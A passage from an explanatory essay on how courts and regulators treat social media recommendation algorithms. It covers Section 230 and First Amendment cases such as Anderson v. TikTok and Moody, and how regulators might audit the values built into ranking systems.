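Two months later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court used the same idea against a platform. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Her mother sued TikTok because its "For You" page had recommended a video of the challenge. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, since another user had made the video. The appeals court revived much of it with a short argument:

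1. By *Moody*, a platform's compilation of posts is its own expressive activity.
2. TikTok's recommendations are such a compilation, so they are TikTok's own speech.
3. Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that someone else provided.
4. It therefore doesn't protect TikTok from claims over its recommendations.

The court added that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it. It decided only that her mother could pursue the claim, not that TikTok was responsible for her death.

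The third step is the weakest. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is the newspaper's expression, but other people still wrote the letters. Congress passed Section 230 largely so that online services could choose among users' posts without becoming liable for them. If every choice turned a post into the platform's own speech, little of that protection would remain. The second step is also questionable, because TikTok's feed depends heavily on how users act, and the Court in *Moody* did not address feeds that depend only on user behavior.

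The two rules give companies reasons to describe the same feed in opposite ways.

| How the company describes its feed | Protection from government regulation | Protection from lawsuits over posts |
|---|---|---|
| "It expresses our editorial judgement" | Stronger, under *Moody* | Weaker, under *Anderson* |
| "It reflects what users do" | Uncertain, because of the footnote | Stronger, under the older reading of Section 230 |

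A company would like both Section 230 and the First Amendment to protect its recommendations, and some courts have in effect allowed this. In *M.P. v. Meta* (February 2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 blocked her claim. In July 2025 a divided New York appeals court dismissed similar claims over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were third parties' content, and the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech.

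The second half of that reasoning is also a reply to *Anderson*. A company that loses Section 230's protection isn't automatically liable, because it can still argue that the Constitution protects its speech. That argument may fail, because speakers are sometimes liable for harm they cause.

A federal appeals court considered the footnote in September 2025, when it ruled on NetChoice's challenge to a California law. The court declined to block the part of the law that bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. It thought that whether a personalised algorithm is expressive might depend on how it works, so NetChoice could not settle the matter for all its members at once. If later courts follow this approach, a company that wants constitutional protection may have to present evidence of what its ranking formula is meant to express. That could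 give companies a reason to produce in court the code, memos and test results that auditors have struggled to obtain.

### Could a regulator examine the values themselves?

Two hypothetical feeds show how far these laws reach. One maximises viewing time and keeps many people awake until two in the morning. The other does no measurable harm, but shows five posts about getting rich for every post about looking after other people.

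European regulators could act on the first feed if the platform had failed to assess or reduce a risk to health, but they would have little basis for acting on the second. The platform would have to name its main parameters, and an auditor could confirm that it had, but no article requires it to justify giving wealth five times as much attention as kindness. In Australia, users could leave either feed. In the United States, someone harmed by the first might try to sue, while a company that deliberately chose the second could claim it as protected expression. Only the Chinese regulator could object to the second because of the values it promotes. In 2024, Chinese platforms closed the accounts of several influencers for showing off their wealth.

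This makes a good case for the European and American restraint. A government that can reduce a feed's emphasis on money can use the same power to reduce its emphasis on corruption scandals. Rules that target harm limit officials' discretion, because officials have to produce evidence that someone is worse off. They still leave some discretion, since deciding that lost sleep or a narrower range of videos counts as harm requires a value judgement. The DSA's list of risks also includes effects on "civic discourse", about which people with different politics will disagree.

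A regulator could examine a recommender system's values without choosing them by holding the company to its own stated reasons. Article 27 already requires platforms to explain the relative importance of their main criteria, and the Commission can demand internal documents and explanations of how an algorithm works. Published audits have so far checked whether such explanations exist and are easy to find, but auditors could also check whether the explanations are true. For example, Facebook might have justified its 30 points for a long comment by saying that people found such comments meaningful, or that comments led their friends to post more. An auditor who had read the company's survey and experiments could have asked which reason it had used to set the number.
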